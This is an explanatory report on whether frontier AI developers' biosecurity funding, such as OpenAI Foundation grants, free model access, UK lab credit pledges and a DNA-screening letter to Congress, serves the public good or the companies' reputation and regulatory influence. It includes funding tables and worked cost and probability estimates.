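# AI developers' biosecurity spending: public good, reputation or influence over regulation

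## What is the argument about AI developers' biosecurity spending?

AI developers' biosecurity spending is the support that frontier developers, and foundations tied to them, give to work against biological threats. Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models; the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. Biosecurity means preventing, detecting and containing dangerous outbreaks, whether they start in nature, a laboratory accident or a deliberate attack. The companies and foundations make grants, pay outside groups to test models and buy shares in biosecurity start-ups. They also make in-kind contributions, giving computing, model credits, access or staff time instead of cash.

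Critics call much of AI developers' biosecurity spending positioning, meaning that a company chooses it partly for its effect on its reputation or on the rules it will face. Defenders call it gap-filling, meaning that it funds useful work that would otherwise go unfunded. The dispute is sharper because it involves the companies' own products. On May 29, 2026, OpenAI began offering vetted researchers and government agencies free use of its strongest biology model, under the name Rosalind Biodefense. The Miami Herald remarked that OpenAI was offering a defence against a danger it had itself warned the public about.

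### Why AI models raise biological concerns

Making biological weapons has historically required many trained people. The American programme of the Second World War employed around 4,500, according to *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. In the 1990s the Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo tried to make them with fewer than two dozen technical members and failed, though it completed many of the steps.

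Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may make expertise easier to get. They can explain a procedure, adapt it to the user's circumstances and suggest why an experiment went wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment for policymakers, cites a test on which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. But a would-be attacker also has to obtain equipment and regulated materials and do difficult work by hand, and some experts think those barriers remain high.

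People worry that AI models could help both beginners and experts cause biological harm. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that has received OpenAI money, separates help for beginners from help that lets experts do more than they could before. Researchers use the term "biological uplift" for the additional capacity to cause biological harm that a person gains from an AI model, compared with the tools they already had. A model that repeats what a search engine would have found gives no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming.

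Studies of how much AI helps novices with biology have produced different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on difficult computer-based biology problems, and those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 novices spent eight weeks in a real laboratory attempting harmless tasks that resemble the stages of making a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference well within chance. A later pooled analysis suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have had no effect. Hong and colleagues had expected far more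 people to finish in both groups, and with so few finishers their trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

The simplest explanation for the difference between the two studies is that models supply answers more readily than manual skill. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial rated YouTube their most helpful resource, which fits this explanation. Both studies tested models from 2025, and developers have since released stronger ones. It is therefore reasonable to treat the danger as serious and its present size as unsettled, which is also why it matters who pays for the measurements.

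### Evaluations, thresholds and safety frameworks

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards work. Some evaluations are question sets that a model answers alone. Uplift studies, such as the two above, compare people who have a model with people who do not. Nobody can lawfully or ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so researchers use harmless stand-in tasks and disagree about how well those tasks represent building one.

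Developers connect these results to decisions through safety frameworks, published documents that set capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for biology. A model reaches "High" when it meaningfully helps people with basic technical training create known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" when it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the engineering of a threat without human intervention. OpenAI promises to put strong safeguards in place before releasing a High model, and to halt development of a Critical one until it has specified adequate safeguards. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's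 leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI was still using the High and Critical levels in August 2026, when it assessed a new model's hacking abilities.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a document that defines thresholds for biological risk. In 2025 all three added biological safeguards to new models as a precaution. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they did not have definitive evidence that their models had crossed a threshold, and Anthropic added that it could not rule this out. Each company therefore sets its own thresholds, commissions much of the testing and judges the results, which can be interpreted in more than one way.

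### What critics mean by positioning

The charge that AI developers fund biosecurity to position themselves includes at least three claims that each need their own evidence: that the spending helps them define the risk, choose the tests and appear responsible.

AI developers' spending could influence how governments define biological risk. Governments depend on specialists to tell them which biological dangers matter and where to intervene, and a company that pays those specialists may tilt their advice towards remedies that don't restrict its models. OpenAI's action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), counts natural outbreaks, accidental releases and deliberate misuse as biological threats, and most of its proposals would put more AI in the hands of defenders. Critics can fairly say that the plan presents the company's product mainly as a remedy. But the first Trump administration's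 National Biodefense Strategy of 2018, quoted by CSIS, had already grouped the three kinds of threat together. Governments also influence companies, and OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it consults government bodies and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, when it decides which risks to cover. At worst, critics fear regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators serve the regulated industry more than the public.

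The claim about tests starts from the fact that somebody has to write an evaluation before a regulator can require it. Developers pay for question sets, outside evaluators and trials, and the Frontier Model Forum was one of two named funders of the laboratory study by Hong and colleagues. Once a law requires testing, officials may adopt existing tests, including ones that developers helped to shape and expect to pass. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes outside auditors with access to confidential company information, so that the public need not rely on firms "grading their own homework". OpenAI's biodefence plan includes work on shared benchmarks with governments and laboratories, which is useful but would also give the company influence over what counts as a pass.

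A company can gain from looking responsible even if it doesn't influence regulation. Grants against pandemics reassure customers, employees and legislators, and critics suspect that they do so more cheaply than delaying a product would. At the Critical biological level, OpenAI's framework lists contributing to "improved public policy and pandemic preparedness" directly below the promise to halt development, which would cost far more. The cheaper commitment is evidence of a company's intentions only if it is a costly signal, meaning that a company without those intentions would find it too expensive.

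### What defenders mean by gap-filling

The first argument for the spending is that no private buyer has reason to pay what early warning of an epidemic is worth, because it protects everyone, including people who paid nothing for it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues similarly that firms tend to underfund AI safety research because it has high upfront costs and its benefits spill over to others. Governments usually make up such shortfalls, but not always. CSIS warned that the second Trump administration had proposed budget cuts at the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the two federal bodies that CSIS considered central to testing AI for biological risks.

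The OpenAI Foundation, a charity tied to OpenAI, has given $17.2 million to SecureBio, a nonprofit that looks for new pathogens by sequencing the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs. The method does not need a list of known germs, so it could catch an engineered one. The grant is an example of how such spending can fill a gap. SecureBio had built a laboratory that could process more than 80 samples a week but ran it well below that level because of the cost of supplies. The money is mainly for cutting the time from sample to result from fourteen days to three and for sequencing more material.

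Defenders can add that developers have things ordinary donors lack, such as the commercial models with safety filters switched off that the laboratory trial used and only the developers could provide. One company's restraint would not remove the need for protection, because competitors would keep improving their models. SecureBio argues that the world needs defences that do not depend on any single company's safeguards. On this view, a firm that adds to a risk has more reason than anyone else to pay for protection against it, and a recipient that refuses the money on principle leaves the public worse protected.

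The weak point in the argument that this spending is a public good is the assumption that the work would not otherwise be funded, since other donors do fund this field. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, supported SecureBio's detection work before the OpenAI Foundation did, and Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* records a $37,000 grant for the group's AI testing. A defender has to show additionality, meaning that part of the result would not have happened without this particular funder.

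### Motive, effect and value

The same grant can be both positioning and gap-filling, since the first describes why a company paid and the second what the money achieved. Companies also seldom have a single motive. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that firms may have a profit motive to develop safe AI if customers demand it or if they fear costly regulation. Within one firm, a biologist may support a project because it could stop an epidemic, while a colleague on the policy team supports it because a Senate committee will notice it.

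Why a company paid, what the payment changed in policy or public opinion, and how much good the work did are separate questions. A grant made out of self-interest can fund an excellent outbreak detector, and even one made with good intentions can narrow the range of policies that officials consider, because it makes one kind of expert more numerous and better known.

Senior executives from all five companies signed the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter to Congress of June 4, 2026. The letter supports compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA or RNA, and of the customers who place them, for signs of danger. The new duties would fall on DNA suppliers and the makers of synthesis machines, not on AI developers. Founders of Red Queen Bio and Valthos, two start-ups in which OpenAI had invested,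 also signed. These facts give ample grounds for suspecting self-interest. But executives of DNA suppliers signed too, so some of the firms facing the burden want it, and scientists had recommended screening long before chatbots existed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, reported that a screening bill from a Republican and a Democratic senator had been before Congress since February. Vice President J.D. Vance has urged scepticism when large technology firms ask for regulation, on the ground that rules favour companies rich enough to comply. CSIS answered that calls for greater security against biological weapons make good sense. Vance and CSIS could both be right, since a policy can be sound even if companies support it out of self-interest.

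### Observations that could tell the views apart

Outsiders have to infer a company's motives from its conduct, and six features of a payment can help them judge which motive weighed more.

| Feature of the payment | More likely if positioning dominates | More likely if gap-filling dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of project | Work close to pending rules, or work that shifts duties to other industries | Work that specialists already ranked as urgent and short of money |
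| Timing | Announcements beside bills, hearings or model launches | Payments that follow the project's own schedule |
| Publicity | Heavy promotion, vague sums | Published sums and terms, modest promotion |
| Strings attached | A funder's veto over publication, or a say in conclusions | Money tied to a task, with no control over findings |
| Unfavourable findings | Funding stops, or results stay private | The funder accepts publication and renews |
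| Other funders | Others stood ready to pay | Nobody else offered enough |

Actual biosecurity spending rarely fits neatly into one category, as OpenAI's shows. The Star's *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* (2025) reported that the company led a $15 million funding round for Red Queen Bio. An equity stake can earn a return, so the investment may reflect neither charity nor lobbying. OpenAI also divided a $1 million pool among 14 organisations, each also eligible for model credits, but Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used* could not establish how much the Nuclear Threat Initiative received. The missing figure makes it harder to compare the announcement with the gift, though companies also leave out figures for ordinary reasons. SecureBio says that its OpenAI grant can fund only detection work and places no limits on what it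 may publish, including its separate evaluations of OpenAI's models. This is the recipient's own account, and written terms cannot show whether anyone softens their writing in the hope of another grant.

A finding is not always clearly favourable or unfavourable to a company. The small effect that Hong and colleagues found weakens both the companies' warnings about their own models and the case for expensive safeguards, so an industry funder might welcome it or dislike it. Critics should say in advance which findings they think a company wants, because otherwise they can fit any outcome to their theory.

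### A worked example

Timing attracts the most suspicion. OpenAI published its biodefence plan on June 4, 2026, under the heading "Global Affairs", the same day as the letter to Congress. A company trying to steer regulation would coordinate the two, but so would a company that sincerely thought the danger was growing and wanted both new laws and new research.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, puts a size on the ambiguity. All the numbers that follow are invented for illustration. Let "positioning" mean that reputation or rules tipped the decision to make a grant, and "gap-filling" that the need for the work tipped it. An observer begins undecided, at 50:50, and then sees the company announce the grant beside a policy request. Suppose that such an announcement has a probability of 0.6 under positioning and 0.4 under gap-filling. The rule is:

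new odds = old odds × (probability under positioning ÷ probability under gap-filling)

The fraction is 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, which moves the odds from 50:50 to 60:40. That is some evidence, but hardly enough to accuse anyone. Three clues of the same strength would give 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4, which moves the odds to roughly 77:23. Multiplying them this way is valid only if the clues are independent. The same press office often decides both timing and publicity, so counting both at full strength overstates the evidence.

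Suppose a recipient publishes a finding that damages the company, and the company cancels the grant soon afterwards with no other plausible reason. If the probability of cancellation is 0.30 under positioning and 0.02 under gap-filling (again, invented numbers), the ratio is 15, and the same undecided observer moves to about 94:6 in favor of positioning. If the company keeps the grant, the probabilities are 0.70 and 0.98, and the observer moves only to about 42:58. Keeping the grant is weak evidence against positioning because a company that cares a great deal about its image has good reason not to punish critics in public.

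## What have AI developers paid for, and in what form?

AI developers have supported biosecurity with cash grants, share purchases, free use of their models and staff time. A pound of support can cost the giver far more in one form than in another, yet announcements often add all the forms into a single headline figure. They also mix pledges, which are stated intentions to give, with awards, which have named recipients, and payments, which recipients have received. Several of the largest figures are still pledges.

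### The OpenAI Foundation's money

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit subsidiary. Euronews (2025) reported that in October 2025 OpenAI agreed with regulators to reincorporate the business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit's board kept final authority. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company's shares, which the Observer valued at around $130 billion in spring 2026.

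The Foundation is legally distinct from OpenAI and makes grants from its own assets, but it has financial and personal ties to the company. Every $10 billion added to OpenAI's value adds about $2.6 billion to the Foundation's stake, and the head of the Foundation's resilience programme, Wojciech Zaremba, co-founded OpenAI. Anyone who suspects that the grants serve OpenAI's interests can fairly cite these ties, but counting the grants as corporate spending would credit the company with money the Foundation gave.

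Grants from the OpenAI Foundation are easy to confuse with those from the company. In December 2025 the Foundation awarded $40.5 million to 208 community organisations, and in the same week the company invited proposals for $2 million of research on AI and mental health. Neither sum was for biosecurity. The Foundation added $9.5 million to the community grants and committed another $50 million for 2026, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. The nonprofit had paid out much less in 2024, about $7.6 million according to tax data cited by the Observer, including $1 million to a fund for AI safety research that also supports biological projects.

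The Foundation's largest pledge, made in October 2025 with no end date, is $25 billion for curing diseases and for AI resilience, its term for helping society withstand the risks of AI. On March 24, 2026, the Foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, said in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in life sciences, jobs, resilience and community programmes. Part of that sum counts towards the $25 billion. Taylor named biosecurity as one of three initial areas within resilience but gave it no budget.

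In June 2026, Wojciech Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the OpenAI Foundation was "working to finalize" more than $130 million in resilience grants, but Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Foundation Launches $130M AI resilience push* (2026) reported the grants as already launched. The money was for biology, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. For biology, Zaremba favoured defences that work against any pathogen, such as early detection, protective equipment and indoor air cleaning.

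Zaremba did not say how much of the $130 million would go to biology. In late September the front page of the OpenAI Foundation website still linked to his June essay as the latest news on resilience and listed no recipients. If the $17.2 million grant for SecureBio's outbreak detection is part of the $130 million, as its subject suggests, biology receives at least 13% of the total.

The Foundation's medical research grants are better documented and much larger. Zaremba reported a first $100 million for life sciences in April, and *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets in September. Some of those datasets concern epidemiology and could help in an outbreak, but their stated purpose is to study and treat disease in general. Counting them as biosecurity spending would make the Foundation's known biosecurity giving look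 about 14 times as large as it is.

### What OpenAI the company has given

OpenAI's own cash grants for biosecurity are small. On August 17, 2026, it announced awards to 14 policy projects, most about tax, jobs, energy or public services. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes only one that deals with biological threats, a project by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). NTI will examine whether the law allows organisations in different countries to share information about AI-related biological risks, then design a basic system for doing so. Hayley Severance of NTI told Scientific American that differing national rules leave developers and biosecurity experts unsure what they may discuss with each other.

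Besides the $1 million in cash, the 14 projects share up to $1 million in model credits, which are prepaid allowances for using a developer's models. Scientific American reported that each recipient could get up to $1 million in credits, but OpenAI's announcement and Semafor, which received the details from OpenAI in advance, both give that figure as the total for the group. NTI's exact share is unknown, but an equal split would give it about $71,000 in cash for a six-month project, or $12,000 a month. Open Philanthropy once recommended $7,831,500 over three years for NTI's work on catastrophic biological risks, or about $218,000 a month. OpenAI's grant is therefore too small to make it one of NTI's main funders, though this study may still depend on the grant.

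OpenAI's larger contribution is in kind. Its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes two ways to get access to the company's biology model, GPT-Rosalind. Outside developers can apply for sponsored use and help launching their tools. American agencies and allied partners with public health or biodefence missions can request access for work such as early warning and vaccine development. The first partners included Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which develops vaccines against epidemic diseases. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* also lists Fourth Eon and SecureDNA, which use the model for DNA screening.

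OpenAI's application page, *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, offers free use of the model through the company's API, the interface that other software uses to connect to it. OpenAI put no monetary value on the programme. It asks applicants what they could accomplish "with different levels of funding", which leaves open whether some might receive cash. It gives priority to teams with a clear plan for sharing their results.

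OpenAI offers the free programme alongside paid government work. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (Buntz, 2026) lists a $200 million Defense Department pilot and deployments at three national laboratories, including Lawrence Livermore. Free access for an existing or likely customer is partly marketing, which weakens any claim that its whole value is a donation.

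OpenAI's spending on its two start-up investments is also hard to determine. It led a $15 million round in Red Queen Bio, which plans to prepare medical countermeasures against AI-enabled threats before they appear. According to TechInformed's *OpenAI leads $15 million seed in Red Queen Bio for AI biosecurity*, the other investors included Cerberus Ventures, Fifty Years and Halcyon Futures. OpenAI's Startup Fund had earlier invested in Valthos, a biosecurity software company. Particle News' *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense program and GPT-Rosalind model* put that round at $30 million, with Lux Capital and Founders Fund also taking part. OpenAI spent less than the $45 million total, but neither outlet gave its share.

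### Money from the other developers

Four of the five companies contributed to the AI Safety Fund, which supports outside research. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as backers, alongside the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The fund began in late 2023 with over $10 million. The Forum took over managing it after the first manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that the institute was closing.

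The announcement covered 11 grantees, who together received more than $5 million for work on several themes, including biology. The California Institute of Technology is working on detecting engineered proteins that imitate dangerous ones, and the British firm Faculty AI is automating tests of models for biosecurity risks. SecureBio received a grant to test whether AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, can execute steps that could enable large-scale harm. The Forum did not publish the size of each grant or each backer's contribution, so the amount that went to biology is uncertain, as it is for the Foundation's $130 million.

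The fund also shows that OpenAI's spending can be hard to tell apart from its charity's. The Forum lists OpenAI among the companies that supported the fund, but the Observer found a $1 million grant to a safety fund at the Meridian Institute in the charity's tax data. At least part of what the public would take for a corporate contribution therefore seems to have come from the charity.

Meta was not among the four companies behind the fund, and its spending on biosecurity is unknown, though not necessarily zero. Developers also pay for safeguards, internal testing and outside evaluators, but seldom disclose the cost. OpenAI's Rosalind announcement lists no costs for its work with external testing groups, government institutes and Los Alamos National Laboratory. A company that publicises each grant will look both more generous and more suspicious than one that spends the same amount quietly.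 OpenAI is prominent in any list of payments partly because it publicises its grants.

### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

The largest commitments OpenAI or Anthropic has made to a single biosecurity project are to a planned British laboratory. On October 24, 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* set out plans for an independent non-profit organisation that will use AI against biological threats. It will first work on detecting new threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. The government said the lab was backed by "up to £300mn of government funding and company commitments".

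Only £100 million of the funding is public money. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models through Rosalind Biodefense. Anthropic will provide "up to" £100 million, which includes staff time for technical support as well as model credits and access. Google DeepMind's scientists will join research projects, and the company "will look to" provide access to its models. Basecamp Research, a British company that develops AI for biology, will lend models and expertise. Neither of these last two contributions has a stated value.

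OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing credits for their own models to the UK's AI Biosecurity Lab, according to *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) from WAM, the Emirati news agency. The lab cannot spend these credits on scientists, laboratory supplies or a competitor's system. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, noted that the companies are not giving cash and that the announcement gave no director, site or start date. The announcement also gave no period for the £100 million of public money, so an annual budget cannot be calculated.

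The lab is part of a wider programme with a larger public share. A further £65 million will go to outbreak monitoring and countermeasures against priority pathogens, bringing the government's biosecurity initiative to £165 million. Matt Clifford, who leads international affairs at Anthropic and used to advise the Prime Minister on AI, welcomed the lab and applauded the government's foresight, according to Reid (2026) in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*. Stan noted that the chip company Nvidia had made a similar offer of $250 million in computing to British AI safety research the same month.

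The main payments and commitments are set out in date order below, with the company and the Foundation kept apart.

| Date | Payer | Recipient and purpose | Amount | Form | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 onwards | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropies | AI Safety Fund: research on AI risks, some of them biological | Over $10m, apparently including $1m from OpenAI's nonprofit | Grants | Partly paid: over $5m to the 11 newest grantees |
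| By 2025 | OpenAI Startup Fund | Valthos: biosecurity software | Unknown share of a $30m round | Shares | Invested |
| October 2025 | OpenAI Foundation | Curing diseases and AI resilience | $25bn, biological share unstated | Not specified | Pledged, no end date |
| 2025 | OpenAI | Red Queen Bio: medical countermeasures | Unknown share of a $15m round | Shares | Invested |
| May 2026 | OpenAI | Rosalind Biodefense: vetted developers and agencies | No value published | Free model use and launch support | Open to applicants |
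| June 2026 | OpenAI Foundation | Four areas of AI resilience, including biology | Over $130m, biological share unstated | Grants | No full list of recipients |
| 2026 | OpenAI Foundation | SecureBio: outbreak detection | $17.2m | Grant | Awarded |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | NTI: sharing information on biological risks across borders | Unknown share of $1m in cash and up to $1m in credits | Cash and credits | Awarded, results due in 2027 |
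| October 2026 | OpenAI | UK AI Biosecurity Lab | £100m | Computing, credits and access | Pledged |
| October 2026 | Anthropic | UK AI Biosecurity Lab | Up to £100m | Credits, access and technical support | Pledged |
| October 2026 | Google DeepMind | UK AI Biosecurity Lab | No value published | Research collaboration, possible model access | Pledged |

The amounts cannot be meaningfully added up because they may overlap. The $17.2 million may be part of the $130 million, which probably counts towards the $25 billion. OpenAI's pledge to the British lab also includes access through Rosalind Biodefense, so valuing that programme separately could count the same access twice.

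### What £100 million of credits costs a developer

The face value of a credit is what a customer would pay for the same use. The developer's cost depends on how much of the allowance the lab uses, what it costs to run the models, and whether the lab's use takes the place of a sale. In symbols:

cost = F × u × [c + s × (1 − c)]

Here F is the face value of the credits, u is the share of them that the lab uses, and c is the marginal (extra) cost of supplying £1 worth of use at list price. The share of that use which the developer would otherwise have sold at full price, to the lab or to another customer, is s. For each £1 of use, the developer loses the whole £1 if the use replaces a sale and only c if it doesn't.

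If the lab uses 70% of its credits, marginal cost is 40p in the pound, and 10% of the use replaces a sale, the part in brackets is 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.46. Multiplying by 0.70 and £100 million gives about £32 million. These inputs are assumptions chosen to show the range, since the actual figures depend on prices, hardware and demand that outsiders cannot observe.

| Assumed situation | Credits used | Marginal cost per £1 | Use that replaces a sale | Cost of £100m in credits |
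|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light use, plenty of spare computing | 50% | 20p | None | £10m |
| Moderate use | 70% | 40p | 10% | £32m |
| Full use of expensive models | 100% | 60p | 25% | £70m |
| Full use, no spare computing | 100% | Any | 100% | £100m |

The result depends most on whether the developer has spare chips. If it does, a gift of credits costs it little more than electricity and wear. If customers are queuing for the same chips, the developer could have sold the hours it gives to the lab, and the gift costs close to its face value. The calculation leaves out the cost of training the model because the developer would have trained it anyway. A developer could fairly argue that its prices must recover that cost and that the lab benefits from the training, but this affects the value of the gift rather than its cost to the developer.

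Unused credits may matter just as much. The lab would have to use £2 of AI services for every £1 it spent on staff, equipment and everything else to exhaust both companies' pledges while spending its £100 million of public money. That is a lot for an organisation that also depends on laboratory work. The lab could still be a heavy user, because OpenAI's pledge includes computing, and training a specialised biological model can need a lot of it.

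If the moderate case held for both companies, the lab's £300 million would cost about £164 million, with taxpayers paying £100 million and the developers £64 million. In the light case, the total would be £120 million. Anthropic's support may include engineers' time, which costs nearly the same whether or not computing is scarce, so the company's true cost could be higher than the formula implies.

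Credits are worth their full price to a lab only if it would otherwise have bought the same service with cash. They would not have bought the supplies that SecureBio's detection laboratory was short of. But for a lab analysing large amounts of sequencing data, free access to a strong model could be worth more than the developer spends on providing it.

### How large are the sums beside the donors' wealth?

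The Foundation's biosecurity giving is tiny relative to its $130 billion stake. The $1 billion it planned to invest in a year, across all programmes, is about 0.8% of the stake. The $130 million for resilience is 0.1%, and the SecureBio grant is about 0.013%. The full $25 billion pledge would take 19%, over an unspecified number of years.

Anthropic's operating expenses last year were more than $12 billion, according to the broadcaster CNA. At the exchange rate CNA used, the £100 million pledge is about $134 million, or at most 1.1% of those expenses if Anthropic supplied all of it in one year. Spread over five years, it would be about 0.2% a year at face value and less than 0.1% at the moderate estimate of cost.

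These percentages are easy to misread. The Foundation's stake consists of shares, which it would have to sell or borrow against to raise cash, and the $130 billion figure implies that OpenAI is worth $500 billion. If OpenAI's value has since doubled, the Foundation's percentages halve without any change in its giving. Anthropic's operating expenses are a poor guide to how much it could afford to give away. The biosecurity spending figures are also incomplete, because they omit safeguards, staff time and evaluations that nobody has priced.

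A small percentage also doesn't show whether a payment was useful. NTI's legal study may need only tens of thousands of dollars, and its usefulness doesn't depend on how rich its funder is. The ratios are better for judging how much more a donor could give. If the OpenAI Foundation spent 1% of its $25 billion pledge on biosecurity, that would be $250 million, more than 14 times its grant to SecureBio.

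## Does the spending change how governments define biological risk?

Even a payment that is tiny relative to its donor's wealth could matter a great deal if it changed what officials believe the danger is. Critics accuse AI developers of seeking that influence in two opposite ways. Some allege that developers present biological danger as a matter for DNA suppliers and public health agencies, which draws attention away from their own models. Others, including the investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, allege that developers overstate the danger so that new rules will burden their rivals. Those rivals are mostly makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The makers cannot monitor how people use these models or take them back.

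The two accusations are compatible, since a company could call the danger grave and still argue that someone else should be responsible for preventing it. Supporting either one requires evidence that an official definition or priority changed and that the developers' money was a likely cause.

### OpenAI's biodefence plan

OpenAI's June 2026 plan is the best document for testing deflection because it sets out a company's whole view of the problem. Its list of challenges facing the world starts with emerging diseases and drug-resistant infections and ends with deliberate misuse. OpenAI adds that many of these challenges come from "factors independent of AI", which is true and also suits a company that sells AI.

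OpenAI proposes to give trusted institutions access to its models, speed up work on medical countermeasures, build early warning systems, improve diagnosis and response, and measure the results. Only the last of these deals directly with how much the models add to the danger. OpenAI also suggests that governments choose priority missions, create secure places for evaluation, pay for testing facilities, modernise procurement, support manufacturing and connect AI tools to existing health and defence bodies. None of these suggestions would restrict a model, and easier procurement and closer links to AI tools would both help OpenAI sell its products.

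OpenAI does acknowledge the risk from its models, reporting that its own evaluations show advanced models can "meaningfully assist biology workflows". It promises to measure misuse as well as benefits, and to keep supporting independent evaluations and access for government AI institutes. However, it does not ask anyone to enforce these promises. The plan therefore favours the company, because it leaves OpenAI to look after the safety of its own models while governments pay for society's resilience.

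OpenAI's grouping of natural, accidental and deliberate threats is weaker evidence for deflection, because the White House had adopted it eight years earlier. In one place, the government's definition shaped OpenAI's rules. The plan prohibits using its models for dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives a germ new or stronger abilities, and defines that term by a presidential order of May 2025 "or any successor" framework.

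Whether the spending changes government priorities is harder to judge. The first tasks of Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, earlier detection and faster vaccines and treatments, closely match two of OpenAI's five actions. Successful deflection would produce such a match, but health agencies wanted both things long before they had heard of OpenAI. The British government also funded the lab alongside model testing, not instead of it. Reid reported that in the same package it gave another £120 million to the AI Security Institute, the government body that evaluates the most advanced models, which is more than the £100 million of public money for the lab. (The article printed the sums in euros, but its dollar conversion fits pounds.)

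### What the letter to Congress asks and leaves out

The open letter of June 4, 2026 is better evidence for deflection, because the signatories asked for a law that would bind other industries. They want compulsory checks on customers and on orders for "sequences of concern" (genetic code linked to dangerous germs or toxins), and they want suppliers to keep records so that investigators could trace a threat that slipped through. They urged Congress to act in its current session and invited the states to consider their own rules, based on existing federal and industry guidelines.

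They made no requests of AI developers, such as testing, safeguards or reporting of misuse. They also did not say what should count as a sequence of concern, what the penalties should be or who should pay. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warn that AI tools are making it easier to generate sequences that evade screening, so checks against a fixed list may soon be out of date. Developers of biological AI models could help with that problem, and a duty to do so would have fitted easily into a letter about screening.

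The organisers had a practical reason to keep the request narrow, since a letter that also asked for limits on AI models would probably have lost many signatures from companies and free-market economists. Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative-leaning think tank, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the measure was "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial". ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* treats the narrow focus as a diplomatic advantage, because Washington and Beijing could agree on screening without slowing AI development in either country. A critic could still point out that the measure costs AI developers almost nothing.

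The Foundation for American Innovation organised the letter with the Institute for Progress, a nonpartisan think tank. Neither the letter nor its list of signatories states who funds the two organisations. Their funding matters more than that of any one signatory, because organisers choose the subject and signatories can only accept or refuse it.

The signatories are easier to examine. The NSCEB (2026), a commission on biotechnology that advises Congress, counted 69 of them when the letter appeared, and others signed later. Based on the affiliations on the Foundation for American Innovation's list and the payments already described, the original 69 divide as follows.

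| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of the five frontier developers | 9 | Heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI |
| Staff of the OpenAI Foundation | 2 | Wojciech Zaremba, Jacob Trefethen |
| Leaders of groups with an OpenAI investment, grant or free model access | 5 | Founders of Red Queen Bio and Valthos, head of NTI |
| Executives of DNA synthesis companies | 8 | Twist Bioscience, Ansa Biotechnologies, ATUM |
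| Staff of the two organisers and their affiliates | 5 | Zach Graves, Alec Stapp |
| Everyone else | 40 | Scientists, former officials, legal scholars, investors |

At least 16 of the 69 signatories, or 23%, worked for a developer or its foundation, or led a group with a known financial tie to OpenAI. The true share may be higher, because the list does not show consultancies or shareholdings, and the last group includes technology investors. It could have been slightly lower on the day of signing, because OpenAI announced NTI's grant two months later.

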